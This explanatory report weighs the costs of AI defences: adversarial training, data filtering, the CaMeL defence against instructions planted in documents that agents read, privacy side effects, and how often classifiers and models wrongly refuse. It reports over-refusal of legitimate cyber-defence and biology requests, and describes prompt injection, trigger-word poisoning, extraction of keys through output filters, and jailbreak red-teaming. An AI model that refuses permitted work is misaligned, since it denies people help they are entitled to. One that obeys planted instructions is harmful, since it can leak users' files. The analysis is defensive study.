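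More data and computing power have helped further. Bartoldson and colleagues generated 300 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 and trained a much larger network on them. It classified 93.7% of ordinary images correctly, about the same as the undefended network that Yang and colleagues had trained four years earlier, and about 74% of images under attack. But they predicted that, even with more data and computing power, accuracy under attack would level off at around 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the specialised chips then in use. They concluded that the field needs more efficient methods, since larger models alone won't be enough.

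Part of the remaining gap may come from the test. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under attack would also level off near 90%. In about a tenth of cases, the alteration had changed what the picture appeared to show. A model that still gave the original label in those cases would score better on the test while mislabeling what the image now appears to show.

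### How much accuracy robust models lose today

Progress on the standard tests seems to have stalled. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models against a fixed set of four attacks. In April 2026, the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues still led on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images and 73.71% under attack. A modified version had scored 75.28% under the standard attacks, but a different attack reduced that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, the leading model scored 75.22% on ordinary images and 42.67% under attack.

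The leaderboard has no undefended models for comparison, so these scores do not show how much the defence reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added undefended models to compare with 186 robust ones, the newest from 2024. Comparing a robust model with the best undefended model of any kind exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because the two often differ in design. The fairest comparison is between models with exactly the same architecture, which was possible for 90 of the 186.

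| Images | Limit on the attacker | Models compared | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Overall size of the change | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Change to each colour value | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet | Change to each colour value (half as large) | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Change to each colour value | 10 | 14.0 points |

One defended ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its undefended counterpart. This is weak evidence that anyone has eliminated the loss in accuracy, because the margin is small and Bunzel took the undefended figures from published sources instead of training both versions under the same conditions. The loss has shrunk, though. In 2019, the average robust ImageNet model was 25 points less accurate than the best undefended model of the time, and by 2024 the difference was just under 14 points. One of the smallest losses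 on CIFAR-10 came from a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

Losing a few percentage points of accuracy can matter a great deal when the undefended model is nearly perfect. The best ordinary model for CIFAR-10 is 99.5% accurate, so it makes one mistake in 200 images, while the leading robust model makes more than twelve times as many.

Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car meets many ordinary street signs and hardly any that someone has tampered with, so its designers might be tempted to do without robustness. Suppose a system using one of these two models processes a million images, of which attackers have altered 1,000, and the undefended model gets all the altered ones wrong. The robust model would prevent about 740 of those errors but make about 58,000 more on ordinary images. It would be the better choice only if an error caused by an attacker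 were about 80 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That may be so in a system that checks identities at a border, but probably not in one that sorts holiday photographs.

Nearly all the measurements come from small images and attacks with exact numerical limits, so they are weaker evidence about chatbots. Bartoldson and colleagues note that other researchers doubt whether adversarial training is practical for large language models, which are already very expensive to train. The accuracy figures also don't measure any effect on membership inference.

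### Removing material from the training data

Filtering training data also removes information, but the developer chooses directly what to remove. How much this harms the model depends on how well the filter separates dangerous material from everything else.

C4 is a large collection of web pages for training language models. To exclude offensive language, its creators removed every page that contained any word from a list originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the excluded pages' topics, dialects and mentions of different groups, and found that this crude filter had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities.

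The method made this kind of error likely. The list included the word "sex", which appears in pornography but also in health advice and anti-discrimination laws. It also included slurs, which appear in abuse, in reports about abuse, and in the speech of people who have reclaimed them. One match was enough to exclude a page, so long pages were more likely to be excluded than short ones. If harmless writing on a subject uses a listed word once every 10,000 words on average, the filter will remove about 5% of 500-word pages on that subject, but nearly 40% of 5,000-word pages.

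*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a more favourable result, that filtering dangerous material out of an open-weight model's training data caused little loss of general ability. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so a user can remove a safety classifier or train the model to stop refusing. Teaching the model knowledge it never acquired takes more work.

The two results are compatible, because they concern different filters and measure different things. A filter that targets a narrow body of dangerous knowledge can leave most subjects untouched, whereas one based on a list of common words affects every subject in which people use them. A general ability score is also an average. If questions on virology make up 1% of a test and a model's score on them falls by 30 points, its overall score falls by only 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism of image tests, in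 which a model can fail on a rare class with little effect on its total score. To measure a data filter's side effects, developers would need to test the model on harmless topics close to the ones they removed, and on the dialects of the people whose writing the filter was most likely to exclude.

A data filter is also harder to adjust than a filter on requests. Anthropic could narrow its biology classifier without retraining the main model. If a data filter removes too much, the developer has to train the model again on the missing text or leave users to supply the relevant documents.

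### Agents that read untrusted documents

An AI agent that reads email or web pages has much the same problem as the classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' example, because it depends on text in which an attacker may have planted instructions. If the agent follows them, it might forward private files to a stranger.

CaMeL is a defence that limits how much the text an agent reads can influence it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the organiser's address in some meeting notes and send that person a summary. A planning model writes a short program for the whole task before it sees the notes. Separate software then runs the program. An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a new step, because the plan is already complete.

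The attacker could still plant a false address. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the label against a set of rules before the agent uses a tool. A rule might forbid the agent to send confidential text to an address from an untrusted document. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with sandboxing, which limits the tools a program can use. If a sandbox allows email, a planted instruction can still make the agent leak data in an email that looks normal.

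Defences of this kind can stop an agent from finishing legitimate tasks. Researchers often measure the loss with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while some of the content they read contains planted instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) used it to compare the CaMeL and DRIFT systems with defences that only change the agent's prompt. When nobody was attacking it, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 63.2% of the tasks without any defence and 28.1% under one of the strictest defences.

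The same defence reduced the success rate of a standard set of planted instructions from 50.4% to 0.3%. The attacks also reduced the undefended agent's completion rate on its ordinary work to 40.1%, compared with 30.8% for the defended agent. The defence therefore lowered the completion rate by about 35 percentage points in normal conditions but only about 9 during an attack.

Performance under normal conditions matters more to most users. If one task in 1,000 involves a planted instruction, then in every 2,000 tasks the defence will prevent about one successful attack and stop the agent from completing about 700 tasks that it otherwise would have. A company whose agent can make bank transfers might accept that, but someone who wants help with a reading list would not. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, and stronger models may lose less performance.

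Some of the loss comes from poor documentation, which developers can fix. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents that work together. In its tests, the system needed a full description of each tool's output format. An ordinary agent can call a tool and look at the result, but CaMeL's planning model has to write a program that handles the result before seeing it. Neither benchmark in the study included these descriptions, so the researchers added them. They consider this a modest task that developers need to do only once for each set of tools, not an inherent limitation of the method.

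Better documentation won't help when the right plan depends on what a document says. If a user asks an agent to do whatever the landlord's latest email requires, nobody can write the full program before reading the email. The agent then has to either take instructions from the email, which could let an attacker instruct it too, or ask the user for approval before it acts.

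## Can a defence against one risk make another worse?

A defence against one kind of attack can make another kind easier. Developers will probably not notice this unless they try the other attack, although their ordinary tests will show a loss of accuracy. Researchers have run many such trials, mostly on small models that classify images or personal records. Some defences considerably increased other risks, while others reduced risks they were not designed for.

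### Overfitting and memorisation

Duddu and colleagues attribute these side effects to two properties of trained models. A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record, and they measure it by comparing models trained with and without that record:

memorisation = P(correct label, record included) − P(correct label, record left out).

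Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model many times, and the model correctly diagnoses one woman's rare disease in 90% of the runs that include her record and 20% of those that don't. The difference, 0.7, is her memorisation score. A patient with common symptoms would score close to zero, because the model can learn the same pattern from other patients. A model can also memorise without overfitting much. Language models can repeat passages of their training data word for word and still handle new text well.

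Duddu and colleagues predict side effects by looking for factors that link a defence to a risk. For example, adversarial training widens the gap between how a model behaves on its training data and how it behaves on other data. Membership inference relies on that gap, so they expect adversarial training to make it easier. Other factors include model size, the amount of training data and the number of rare cases in that data. When some factors suggest a higher risk and others a lower one, someone has to judge which matters most.

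### What earlier studies found

Duddu and colleagues surveyed published results on seven defences and eight risks. They listed 14 of the 56 defence-risk pairs as unexplored. The table gives the main results for five of the defences, including two meant to improve fairness. In attribute inference, an attacker works out a hidden trait such as someone's race. In reconstruction, the attacker recovers training records or other confidential inputs.

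| Defence | Risks that tend to fall | Risks that tend to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Model theft, membership inference, reconstruction, unequal accuracy |
| Removing outliers from training data | Evasion, poisoning | Membership inference, attribute inference, unequal treatment |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference, attribute inference, reconstruction | Evasion, unequal accuracy |
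| Training for equal treatment of groups | Attribute inference, unequal treatment | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference |
| Explaining each decision | None consistently | Evasion, poisoning, model theft, all three privacy risks above |

Models tend to memorise unusual records. If a developer removes these outliers to protect privacy and retrains the model, it memorises other records, which then become easier to identify.

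The table shows only the direction of each effect. The effects may differ greatly in size, since the studies used different data and models. Some of the directions are also disputed. For example, one study found that differential privacy can make a model resist evasion if the developer chooses suitable training settings.

### Testing the predictions

The framework agrees with most of the published results, but Duddu and colleagues built it from the same literature, so the agreement is weak evidence that it can predict new results. They also tested it on two pairs of defence and risk that had not been studied before, which they chose because they already had convenient software for them.

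Researchers predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs. In a test on census records with ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, while the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 attributes, the privacy benefit disappeared, as they had expected.

They also predicted that explanations of a model's decisions would reveal the overall make-up of its training data. The attacker had to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the records. With 15 attributes and one method of explanation, the attacker was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models leaked more, which supports the framework. The results were mixed for its prediction that extra attributes would reduce the leak. The attacker's accuracy fell to 50% with 35 attributes,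 but was 70% in a separate test with all 42.

Waheed and colleagues used their AMULET library to examine three more pairs. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on attribute inference. On census data, the attacker's accuracy changed by less than 3 percentage points. On face photographs, accuracy at inferring race rose from about 67% to 72% at one setting, but the measurements were noisy and accuracy at inferring sex fell slightly.

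The researchers then tested whether adversarial training makes a model easier to copy. As they strengthened the training, the copies generally agreed with the original more often, and agreement on census data rose from 95% to 98%. They suggest that the defence may increase the risk of theft. But in a separate experiment, copies of undefended census models agreed with the originals 99% of the time. The two experiments may not be fully comparable, but they give little reason to think that adversarial training made the census models easier to steal.

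Removing outliers did not meaningfully affect copying either, but it made the original model less accurate. When the team removed 40% of the records, accuracy on census data fell from about 85% to 78%.

### Adversarial training and membership inference

There is stronger evidence for the effect of adversarial training on membership inference. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences on three collections of images. They measured the membership advantage, which is the share of training images that the attacker correctly flags minus the share of other images it wrongly flags. Guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%.

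The largest reported increase in the advantage was 4.5 times, on a small collection of face photographs. It must come from one of the three defences that calculate a guaranteed limit on the effect of an alteration, because the other three raised the advantage on those photographs by at most 3.2 times, from 11.7% to 37.7%. The largest increase was about 2 times on pictures of clothing and 3.5 times on CIFAR-10.

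| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 14.9% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.3% | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 90.1% | 25.9% | 34.3% |
| TRADES | 88.0% | 46.5% | 34.2% |

Adversarially trained models can leak information about their training images because they generalise poorly to new ones, which also limits their accuracy. The standard adversarially trained model correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered new ones. An attacker who can observe such differences has evidence about which images were in the training set.

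How much a model leaks also depends on the training method. Compared with standard adversarial training, TRADES resisted evasion about as well, was slightly more accurate on ordinary images, and had a membership advantage a third lower. Much of the extra leakage is therefore unnecessary for that level of robustness.

These figures also come from conditions that favour the attacker. Song and colleagues chose the decision threshold that worked best for the attacker, and half of their test images came from the training set, whereas in reality most candidates would not be in it. Suppose an attack flags 75% of the people in a data set and 24% of everyone else, which gives an advantage of 51%. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are in the data, the attack flags 75 of them and 2,376 others, so only about 3% of the people it flags are in the data. Average results also can't show whether the attacker could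 be nearly certain about a few people.

The face experiment is also limited because all 38 people in the collection had photographs in both the training and test sets. The attacker was therefore learning whether the developer had used a particular picture, not whether a particular person was in the data.

Membership inference also works less well on models that generalise. Waheed and colleagues found that a well-trained undefended model was not susceptible on about 200,000 face photographs, so they had to overfit a model deliberately to test the attack. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof that a larger training set reduces the extra risk from adversarial training. A hospital with records of a few hundred patients therefore has more reason to worry than a company with millions of pictures, and the fact that a patient's record is in the training data is also more sensitive.

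### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy makes membership inference harder, but it can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Clipping, which limits each record's influence on training, affects unusual records most because the model gets them wrong more often and they therefore produce larger corrections.

In an invented example, a data set contains 950 records from a majority and 50 from a minority. Each majority record would move the model by 1 unit and each minority record by 10, and records in the same group push in the same direction. Without clipping, the minority contributes 500 of the 1,450 units, or about a third. If the developer clips each record's effect to 1 unit, the minority contributes 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Noise with a typical size of 50 units would then be small next to the majority's 950 units but as large as the minority's contribution.

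Bagdasaryan and colleagues documented this kind of disparity in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019). According to a summary by Duddu and colleagues, differential privacy widened the accuracy gap between majority and minority groups, and a smaller privacy budget widened it further. The size of the effect depended on the model's design.

Rare groups can lose more accuracy and may also get less privacy in practice. The guarantee sets the same upper limit on leakage for every record, but attackers usually learn much less than the limit allows about a typical record, and can come closer to it with unusual ones.

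Duddu and colleagues suggest balancing the classes in the training data, for example by including rare cases more often. Copying records to do this weakens the privacy of the people they describe. Under differential privacy, a record that appears once can change an outcome's probability by a factor of at most e^ε. If it appears ten times, the limit becomes e^(10ε). With ε = 1, the limit rises from about 2.7 to about 22,000. Collecting records from more people in the minority would avoid this problem.

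The same limit on small groups can protect a model from poisoning. Waheed and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to classify sentences by sentiment. They poisoned some of the 67,349 training sentences so that a trigger word would make the model give the label the attacker chose. The table shows how often the trigger worked.

| Poisoned sentences | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
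|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.9% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Differential privacy almost eliminated the attack when there were few poisoned sentences but had nearly no effect when there were many, so testing it at only one level of poisoning would have been misleading. It reduced ordinary accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points with ε = 8 and 7.6 points with ε = 1.

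The training method can't distinguish 67 planted sentences from 67 genuine ones in an uncommon dialect, so it may suppress what the model learns from both. The experiment did not measure accuracy separately for different groups of writers, so it can't show whether this happened.

The experiment is also unusual because it tests a side effect on a language model. Waheed and colleagues compare it with earlier studies of differential privacy and poisoning, all of which used simpler models or small networks. Their other tests of unintended effects used images and census records. The language model, Llama-3.2-3B, only had to choose a label for each sentence, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that writes long answers.

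### Why removing duplicates can break a privacy guarantee

Removing duplicates before training can help an attacker find out whether a particular record is in the training set, because whether one record is kept can depend on another. Suppose the attacker wants to know whether Ana's photograph is in the set, and can add a copy of it. Some developers delete every record that has a duplicate, so the attacker's copy would stay only if Ana's photograph was not there. The attacker can learn about Ana by checking whether the model trained on the copy. This check is easier because the attacker can choose a copy that the model is likely to memorise.

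Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, allowing the attacker to misidentify only one in 10,000 images that were not in the training data. The attack correctly identified 98% of the target images that were in the data. The strongest earlier attack they tested, run without deduplication, identified about 6%. When the developer kept one copy of each exact duplicate, the success rate fell to 41%, because the remaining copy was sometimes the attacker's. But when the software also removed near-duplicates, keeping one image from each group, an attacker who added eight altered copies still succeeded 90% of the time.

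Differential privacy limits the influence of every record, but it does not necessarily prevent this, because the usual proof applies only to the data that reaches the training algorithm. The proof shows that two data sets differing by one record will produce similar models. If the developer removes duplicates first, two collections that differ only in Ana's photograph can become very different training sets.

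In the experiment, the attacker added 256 near-duplicates of one target photograph. The software treated each as a duplicate of the target but not of one another. It removed all 256 if the target was in the data and kept them if it wasn't, so one photograph changed 256 training examples. By the same reasoning as for copied records, the guaranteed limit was then e^(256ε), which is far too large to protect anyone.

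For nominal privacy budgets (ε) of 1, 1.5 and 3, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that the whole system's leakage corresponded to values of at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. In the basic definition, raising ε from 1 to 7.5 raises the permitted change in an outcome's probability from a factor of 2.7 to about 1,800. The training algorithm was working correctly, but its proof did not cover the whole system, so a developer who quoted its guarantee for that system would have been understating the possible leakage.

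To restore the guarantee, the developer has to include deduplication in the privacy calculation. If one person's record could change at most ten examples in the filtered data, training with ε = 0.1 would keep the total ε at 1. This requires a deduplication method that enforces that limit and much more noise, which would reduce accuracy further, probably most for small groups.

Some defences against poisoning can weaken privacy. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending updates instead of their data. A defence called FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that resemble each other, to stop one attacker from posing as many participants. But an attacker can join with data similar to a target's and see whether the system discounts the attacker's updates. If it does, the target is probably taking part. In a small simulation, this attack correctly identified whether the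 target was taking part 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that did not exploit the defence.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates. Without this step, a model may memorise repeated private text even when nobody is attacking the training data, and differential privacy protects records with many copies much less. The attack on deduplication requires someone to plant records and target a known person. For most developers, memorisation of duplicates is probably the larger risk, but they should not advertise a formal privacy guarantee that doesn't account for the deduplication filter.

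### Filters that reveal what they hide

Filters that stop a trained language model from repeating its training data also reveal information about what that data contained. If the model can produce a passage while the filter is on, the passage was not in the data. If the model repeatedly fails to produce text that it would normally complete easily, the filter is probably blocking that text because it was in the data.

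Debenedetti and colleagues used this effect on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, to estimate when its developers had last collected training data. They tested whether Copilot, with its filter on, could produce code from successive versions of a public project. It could produce all the code added after October 2021, which suggests that collection stopped around then. The experiment exposed no secrets because the code was public, but it showed that the method could work on a commercial product whose filter the researchers could not inspect.

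The researchers then simulated a more serious leak with GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models. They added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's list of blocked text. The models had not been trained on these keys, so any leak had to come from the filter. An attacker who knew only the standard opening line of a key file recovered about 90% of the keys. Differential privacy during training would not have helped, because the filter checked output against the original records.

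The attack needed about 340,000 requests per key. A cap of 1,000 requests a day would extend the attack to about 11 months for each key, making it much harder. Better still, developers can remove passwords and keys from the data before they build the model or the filter.

Filters on users' requests can reveal what other users have sent. An attacker may send many similar images to an image classifier, sometimes from several accounts, to find ones that fool it. One defence therefore stores a fingerprint of every image from every user and rejects any that closely resembles an earlier one. But an outsider can submit a picture and learn from the rejection that someone else has already sent it. In a test with 1,000 images that users had sent and 1,000 that they had not, the attacker correctly identified which were which every time.

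If the operator compared each user's images only with that user's own history, the leak would disappear, but attackers could avoid detection by spreading their requests across accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest requiring a random number of similar images before the filter reacts, though they did not test this. The random threshold would make a single rejection less informative but give an attacker more attempts before the filter reacted.

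### Repairs that conflict

Duddu and colleagues suggest several other fixes, including more varied training data, different training settings and changes to model size, but some of these help with one problem and worsen another. A smaller model memorises less, which makes membership inference harder, but adversarial training works best with a large model. Training on more data conflicts less with other goals, though a developer working on rare diseases may not be able to get more data.

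Developers may also want to combine adversarial training with differential privacy, so that each compensates for the other's weakness. Both change the training process, so each may be less effective when they are used together. AMULET can't yet apply both at once, so developers who want both will have to combine them and test the result against each risk themselves.

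## How many legitimate requests do filters block, and can the number fall?

Filters on users' requests block people who meant no harm, a more familiar side effect than leaking data. Anthropic alone has published block rates from 0.036% to about 44% of its traffic. Rates vary because some filters are much stricter than others, but also because companies count different things, such as single requests, whole sessions or questions in a test. Companies often publish a block rate without the number of harmful requests the filter missed, which makes it hard to tell why a rate fell.

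A fall in wrong blocks doesn't by itself show that a filter has become more accurate. Suppose a filter receives 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and blocks 500 of the harmless and 95 of the harmful. Its developer later announces that wrong blocks have fallen by 80%, to 100. If the filter still blocks 95 harmful requests, it has become better at telling the two groups apart. If the developer only raised the threshold for blocking and the filter now blocks 80 harmful requests, legitimate users gain but 15 more harmful requests get through. The developer may also have decided to allow something it used to block, such as help with finding flaws in source code. The filter may then be no more accurate than before, and the added risk depends on who was asking.

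### What the 5% figure for Fable 5 counts

Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and the development of frontier language models. In its launch post, Anthropic reported from early data that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, which at the time meant that Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

A session counts once however many of its requests fall back, so one interruption in a day of programming has the same weight as a conversation in which the classifier flagged every message. The figure also includes requests that Anthropic meant to stop, so it is not a false positive rate. An average over all users can hide a very high rate in one profession. If biologists and chemists accounted for 2% of sessions and all of those fell back, along with 2% of other sessions, the overall rate would still be just under 4%.

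Biologists did fare about that badly at launch. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he still thought the model was obviously the best.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports independent test results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers, which moved it from second place to 94th. If it would have answered the blocked questions about as well as the others, the classifiers blocked roughly 40% of the test. Because these are exam questions, almost all of the blocked requests were harmless. Across all the tests in the comparison, the score dropped only to 74.92%, because most of them were on subjects the classifiers did not block.

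The article also gives a rough measure of how much performance a user loses in a fallback. On Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.0% of tasks overall, 22.8% of those it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which the safeguards diverted answers to Opus 4.8. These figures imply that about 15% of the tasks involved a fallback, at least three times the share of sessions that Anthropic reported. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the 5-point difference may not be entirely due to the weaker model.

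Developers who connect their software directly to the model get no fallback by default. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company's own apps switch models automatically and tell the user, while a developer's blocked request fails and returns a reason code. Wrongly blocked requests are therefore refused outright unless the developer writes code that sends them elsewhere or turns on an automatic fallback.

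### Which blocks count as mistakes

A company and the people who complain about its filter may disagree about what counts as a mistake. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity request that it trains its classifiers to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
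| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until it can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

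A company may pay a penetration tester to try to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Fable 5's classifiers block this harmless work on purpose, so Anthropic would not count the block as an error. A more accurate classifier would not help the tester and might block more of this work. Only a change of policy or a way of checking who is asking would help. Better engineering could, however, help a programmer whose debugging session triggers the same classifier by mistake.

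### The revisions since June

The first revision, a classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report, stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic, which lists debugging as a benign use, did not say how many more. By Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, so the requests using it that the new classifier stopped were mostly harmless too. There is no published evidence that the new classifier distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones better than the old one did.

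The August revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but its effect on the overall session rate depends on what share of the original fallbacks concerned biology. If biology accounted for half of a 5% rate, the overall rate would fall to about 2.9%. Anthropic did not give a new overall rate with the announcement.

Much of this reduction probably came from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The newly allowed requests include explaining lab results, understanding symptoms and learning biology for a course, and a classifier with more detailed rules and training examples can recognise most of these. But Anthropic also reduced the safety margin. Its illustration shows the classifier's boundary moving away from clearly harmless requests and towards dual-use ones, which leaves less margin to catch a disguised request that scores lower than it should.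 Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no detection rate. To separate the two effects, someone would need to run both versions on the same set of disguised harmful requests and compare how many each missed.

By August, the model handling flagged requests had also changed from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so users who still triggered the classifier got help from a newer model.

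Anthropic reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Anthropic also lets everyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In July, its list of things to block included finding flaws that other models could not find. Allowing this work reduces the number of blocked security researchers without making the classifier more accurate, and it means that Anthropic either accepts more risk than it did in July or now thinks the risk is smaller. But the company also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, which increases the number of wrong blocks.

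### Students defending computers under attack

A company knows which requests its filter blocked but usually can't be sure what the users were doing. Campbell and colleagues avoided that problem by studying 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where every student's job was to defend a system. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and counted 291 refusals (12.2%), including deflections and answers too vague to act on.

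| Requests compared by | Group | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| Task | Making a system more secure ("hardening") | 43.8% |
| | Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| | Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| | Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| | Analysing logs | 0% |
| Vocabulary | Contains words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
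| | Does not | 11.2% |
| Authorisation | Mentions the competition, the defending team or permission | 21.8% |
| | Does not | 11.6% |

Requests with attack-like vocabulary were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, but the team found evidence that the models were not simply reacting to certain words. They trained software to predict which requests the models would refuse, and measured its performance by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The software scored 0.827 when given a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning, but 0.572 when given only the suspicious words and claims of authorisation. The models seem to have learned to refuse whatever resembles a harmful request, as defenders' questions often do, so deleting a few words from a list would not fix the problem.

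The vocabulary finding is also only a correlation. The paper describes requests with and without such words as equivalent in meaning, but the researchers sorted requests by keyword and did not match them in pairs. A student who writes "exploit" may be asking for something riskier than one who doesn't.

The evidence on authorisation is a little better because the team also ran an experiment. When they removed the claims from requests but kept the technical task, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, the paper describes these as requests the models had refused, and it doesn't report sending them again unchanged. Models can respond differently when given the same request twice, so some of the refusals might have disappeared anyway.

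The highest rate in the study was 50%, for requests that both mentioned authorisation and used attack-like words. Judging by the other published percentages, only about 120 requests contained such words and about ten of those also mentioned authorisation, so the 50% figure probably represents around five refusals. The rates for individual tasks may also be based on small numbers. Knowing the type of task barely helped the software predict refusals, with a score of 0.569, which suggests that few requests belonged to the tasks with the highest rates.

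The team's method of counting refusals could also have inflated the rates. A program recorded a refusal whenever an answer contained at least one phrase from a list of typical refusal phrases, which included "potentially malicious". It would have counted an answer that helped a student by telling them to look for potentially malicious files as a refusal. Such errors are most likely in the tasks with the highest reported rates, such as malware analysis.

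Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand. The program had marked half of them as refusals, but the researchers judged that 35% were. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't follow for the overall rate of 12.2%. The program's labels matched the researchers' on 80% of the answers, so 35 of the 100 answers it marked must have been mistakes, and it must have missed 5 refusals among the other 100. In the full data, it marked only 291 answers and left 2,099 unmarked. At the same error rates, about 102 of the marked answers would be mistakes and about 105 of the unmarked ones would be refusals, so the true total would be almost the same as the published one. Five missed refusals are too few to support a precise estimate, but 12.2% could be too low as easily as too high.

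Some of the refusals may also have been deliberate. In the paper's main example, a student asks for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application in a network. Llama refused, then agreed after the researchers removed the reference to a competition. Anthropic now classifies attacks on passwords as high-risk dual-use, so Fable 5's classifiers should block that request from anyone. The other findings are harder to excuse, because secure configuration, incident response and the study of malware are all on Anthropic's list of benign uses but had some of the highest refusal rates.

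The study tested models from 2024 on single messages, so its percentages can't be applied to the filters of 2026. Those models refused because of their training, while much of the blocking in Fable 5 comes from separate classifiers that can also consider earlier messages. In a longer conversation, a defender might be able to show what the work is for. Campbell notes in a summary of the study that models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage that was already happening, but this effect disappeared if the request also contained attack-like words or a claim of authorisation.

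### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's research on classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is more useful for judging progress because it reports both wrongly blocked requests and successful attacks.

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak for the prototype described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and none succeeded. But the prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then wrote a much longer description of permitted subjects, used more varied training examples and reset the thresholds. The description mattered because the researchers used another language model to generate training examples from it. If the description of harmless chemistry is thin, the classifier sees few examples of it and may learn to treat the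 whole subject as dangerous.

With these changes, the refusal rate on the same set of weapons subjects fell to about 1.74%. The new version also stopped more of the attacks that participants had tried on the prototype. It made fewer mistakes of both kinds, so the refusal rate fell because the classifier was better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. The main reservation is that participants had designed their attacks for the prototype, and nobody in that programme had tried to find the new version's own weaknesses.

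The better-known figure from the same paper, an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, is for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. The difference between it and the prototype's 44% therefore reflects a narrower scope as well as better accuracy. Even this classifier increased false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions. In automated tests, the model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifier, compared with 14% with its own training alone.

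In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared the older design with three newer ones. They measured refusals on real traffic and had people search for serious flaws, meaning attacks that got useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Traffic refused | Serious flaws found per million attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older: separate checks on request and answer | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100% |
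| One check on both together | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150% |
| Cheap check first, then a better one | 0.036% | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Final: a check on the model's internal activity first | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5% |

The final design refused 0.05% of requests, about a third less than the 0.073% that the older design refused when the researchers measured it alongside the new ones. The paper presents the 0.05% as a large improvement on the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the rest of that drop must come from differences in the traffic, the models or how the researchers set up the classifiers.

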